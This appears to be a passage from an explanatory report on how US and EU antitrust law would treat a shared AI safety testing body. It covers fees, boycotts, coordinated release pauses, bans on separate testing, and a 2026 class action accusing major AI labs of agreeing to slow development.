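Congress reduced these risks for joint research in 1984, then extended the protection to joint production in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Participants are still subject to antitrust law, but the Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to covered activities. It also lets a defendant that wins recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

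The Department of Justice says these two protections are automatic. A third limits damages to the actual loss, but it applies only after the venture or standards body has notified the department and the FTC, and the department has published a notice. In the start-up's case, the limit would cut the damages from $60 million to $20 million if the notification covered the conduct at issue.

| | Joint venture | Standards body |
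|---|---|---|
| Whom the Act protects | The companies in the venture | The body itself, but not the companies taking part in it |
| What it must disclose | Its members, nature and objectives | Its name, main address, and the nature and scope of its standards work |
| When it must file | Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, and of any change in membership | Within 90 days of starting the work |

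To qualify, a standards body must also follow the kind of consensus process that Circular A-119 describes. SAFA would have to show that three large developers don't dominate it.

Even then, SAFA's members could be sued, because its own protection wouldn't cover them. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes, and they won by four votes. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the finding against one of the steel companies. AI companies that packed a SAFA committee to keep out a rival's model could face a similar case.

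### Does model testing qualify?

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that much joint safety work would probably fit the Act's definition of a joint venture, which includes experiments, systematic study, the exchange of research information, and the facilities for such work. Designing attacks on models together or exchanging benchmarks would likely qualify. A common question bank or cyber range would likely qualify on the same reading. MLCommons already notifies the government of membership changes under the Act, according to a Department of Justice notice.

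The Act less clearly covers the final test of a model about to go on sale. It mentions testing connected with a product that the venture itself produces, but a frontier model belongs to one member. The members could argue that they are studying the model together, or that the venture produces a testing service. Both arguments seem reasonable, but a court might reject them.

The Act also excludes activities such as dividing markets, exchanging price or cost information that the venture doesn't need, and restricting the sale or supply of a member's products. An excluded activity isn't automatically illegal, but the Act doesn't protect it. Felstead therefore thinks the Act may cover the tests but not an agreement to pause development when a model fails. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes the protection as partial. Felstead would amend the Act to allow pauses that respond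 to specific dangers, last a limited time and are open to review.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" (coordination between companies without a formal agreement) that restrict competition. A restrictive agreement is still lawful if it brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes only the restrictions indispensable to achieving them, and leaves enough competition in place.

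A 2023 EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements without an individual assessment. It counts technical testing as research, so it could cover a joint testing body, but competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably exceed that in some markets. They could still cooperate, but they would have to show that their agreement doesn't restrict competition or that it meets the four conditions for an individual exemption.

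The Commission's guidelines are more lenient toward standards bodies. A standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, the standard is available on fair terms, and nobody has to follow it. The last condition is awkward for a safety body, which presumably wants its members to follow its standards.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and so avoided competing to clean better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tanks. By analogy, AI companies could agree on a minimum biology test, but could not agree to do no more than that.

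### Four rules a testing body might adopt

#### Fees that burden small rivals

A fee becomes a problem if it keeps rivals out of something they need to compete. Being heavy for a small company doesn't by itself make it unlawful. In 1985 the Supreme Court said that expelling an office-supply shop from a buying cooperative isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something essential to competition.

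Charging D $22.5 million for a certificate that no customer asks for would therefore carry little legal risk. The risk would be much higher if hospitals and banks refused to buy models without the certificate. A valuable certificate is one of the few things that might keep developers from free riding, but it also gives courts more reason to examine its price.

Fees tied to actual costs are easier to defend than equal shares. Under the Shapley value, the body could show D exactly which tests its $10 million pays for. Equal shares would be especially hard to justify if an email showed that the founders had chosen them to keep small companies out. Such an email would also support Cohere's complaint about a cartel.

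#### Penalties on customers who buy untested models

If A, B and C agreed to cut off any customer that also uses an uncertified model, that would be a boycott, and probably the riskiest of the four rules. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue over something similar. The company said that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner, partly under competitors' influence, and that gas suppliers then refused to serve homes that used it.

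The body could instead publish its results and let each customer decide. A hospital that refuses untested models on its own initiative is choosing a supplier. An insurer can make the same choice, as long as it has no agreement with other insurers to do so.

#### A joint decision to hold back a release

The risk depends heavily on what the members have promised.

- **No promise to wait.** A fails a test and decides by itself to delay. This creates little risk, even if the body publishes the result and A faces public pressure.
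- **A promise about one's own model.** Each member agrees not to release a model that fails. This restricts the supply of a member's product, so the 1993 Act doesn't protect it. The members could argue for the rule of reason by comparing the test to an ordinary product standard.
- **A promise about everyone's models.** A fails, and B, C and D must pause too. This looks most like an agreement to produce less, and a court might condemn it without weighing its benefits.

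In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed several schemes for coordinated pauses, including one in which developers share an auditor. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would improve the developers' case for being judged under the rule of reason. But the auditor wouldn't remove the basic problem that one developer's failed test stops another from selling.

Even under the rule of reason, safety isn't a general excuse for restricting competition. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defense because the rule of reason doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would fail for the same reason if they argued only that competition makes them release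 models too soon. They would do better to argue that reliable tests improve competition by helping customers compare products.

A private body could offer Hassabis's review of up to 30 days and let each developer choose its own launch date. If the members agreed not to launch until the 30 days were over, they would be coordinating a delay. If Congress required the delay, complying wouldn't violate antitrust law.

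#### A ban on separate testing

A body might want to stop A from building its own cyber range so that A keeps supporting the shared one. The 1993 Act protects restrictions on a member's other research only if the venture reasonably needs them to prevent misuse of confidential information or of the venture's results. A rule against training on held-out questions meets that condition, but a general ban on A's own cyber tests doesn't.

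The EU's research exemption is somewhat more permissive. It allows a ban on competing research in the same field while the joint work continues, but not afterwards or in unrelated fields.

The body can achieve most of its purpose without a ban by requiring A to keep paying for the ranges already commissioned, as A would have to after an opt-out.

### Why openness helps, and what it costs

Open membership makes it hard for a competitor to claim that the founders shut it out. Published criteria let the testing body show that it rejected a model because of its score, not because of who made it. If members can leave without a heavy penalty, a developer that thinks the tests are too slow can withdraw and compete independently.

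Research groups that use the 1993 Act often have open, changing membership. For example, a research venture called EVESE reports in a notice from the Department of Justice (2023) that one company has left and that membership remains open.

Easy exit from a pooled fund brings back free riding, because a member can leave once the others have committed. The testing body can defend a notice period, or an exit charge that covers costs it took on while counting on that member's money. It would have much more trouble defending a penalty designed to make leaving impossible, or a ban on joining another testing body.

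Size creates a similar conflict, because a body that tests every frontier model does the most for safety but also brings together all the main competitors. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines that presumed some collaborations lawful, such as those whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. Joint research also qualified if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. A testing body that had enrolled every frontier developer could meet neither condition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

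Federal supervision might have made strict rules safer under antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to brokers' fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. SAFA has no such supervisor. President Trump's support for the White House accord is no substitute, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from officials doesn't excuse an illegal agreement.

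### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The two positions are closer than they sound because Amodei's proposals went beyond shared testing. According to Holland & Knight, they included common limits on development and possibly on the computing used for training, which carry much more legal risk than a shared test. Altman was talking about work that could begin under existing law.

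Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying users across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

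The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made a commitment to each other. Public agreement that a slowdown would be good seems weak evidence of that, and antitrust law generally lets competitors ask together for government action, as the staff did in July.

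The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that a judge refused to separate it. That decision doesn't settle whether there was an illegal agreement. The lawsuit is about a slowdown, not joint testing, but if it continues, the plaintiffs may demand the companies' records of their safety talks. SAFA's founders therefore have a good reason to discuss test methods separately from release dates.

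Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said in September that the government was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover AI. He also offered to meet any frontier lab, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

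According to the existing cyber guidance, from 2014, companies are unlikely to break the law by sharing technical details of threats, as opposed to prices or business plans. A similar statement could cover sharing details of a new jailbreak or a way for agents to escape a test environment. It would help less with sharing release dates, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out.

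The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is more hostile to an exemption and said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks legitimate safety cooperation doesn't need an exemption because the law already allows it.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many experts answered, so this is not a representative survey. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competitors. Another, citing the engineers' case, thought that agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all, but still favoured guidance because the government can change it more easily than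 a statute.

At least one expert was open to a formal exemption. A statute could protect the companies from lawsuits by subscribers as well as by the government, whereas guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs and a new administration can withdraw it. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption for exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. "Assistance" is broad and would need careful limits to stop companies from using it to protect an agreement on release dates.

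The government could also sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out the agreement. The Department of Justice cleared an Energy Department agreement in 2025 after finding that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve its purpose. An agreement to share testing might not meet that standard, since developers can already buy tests separately.

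SAFA's simplest step would be to ask the Justice Department for a business review. The department would say whether it currently intended to sue over the plan, or would decline to say. A favourable answer wouldn't prevent a later government case or private lawsuits, but it would give members some reassurance before they committed money. The department reviews specific proposals, so SAFA would first need to decide what it charges, whom it admits and what happens when a model fails.
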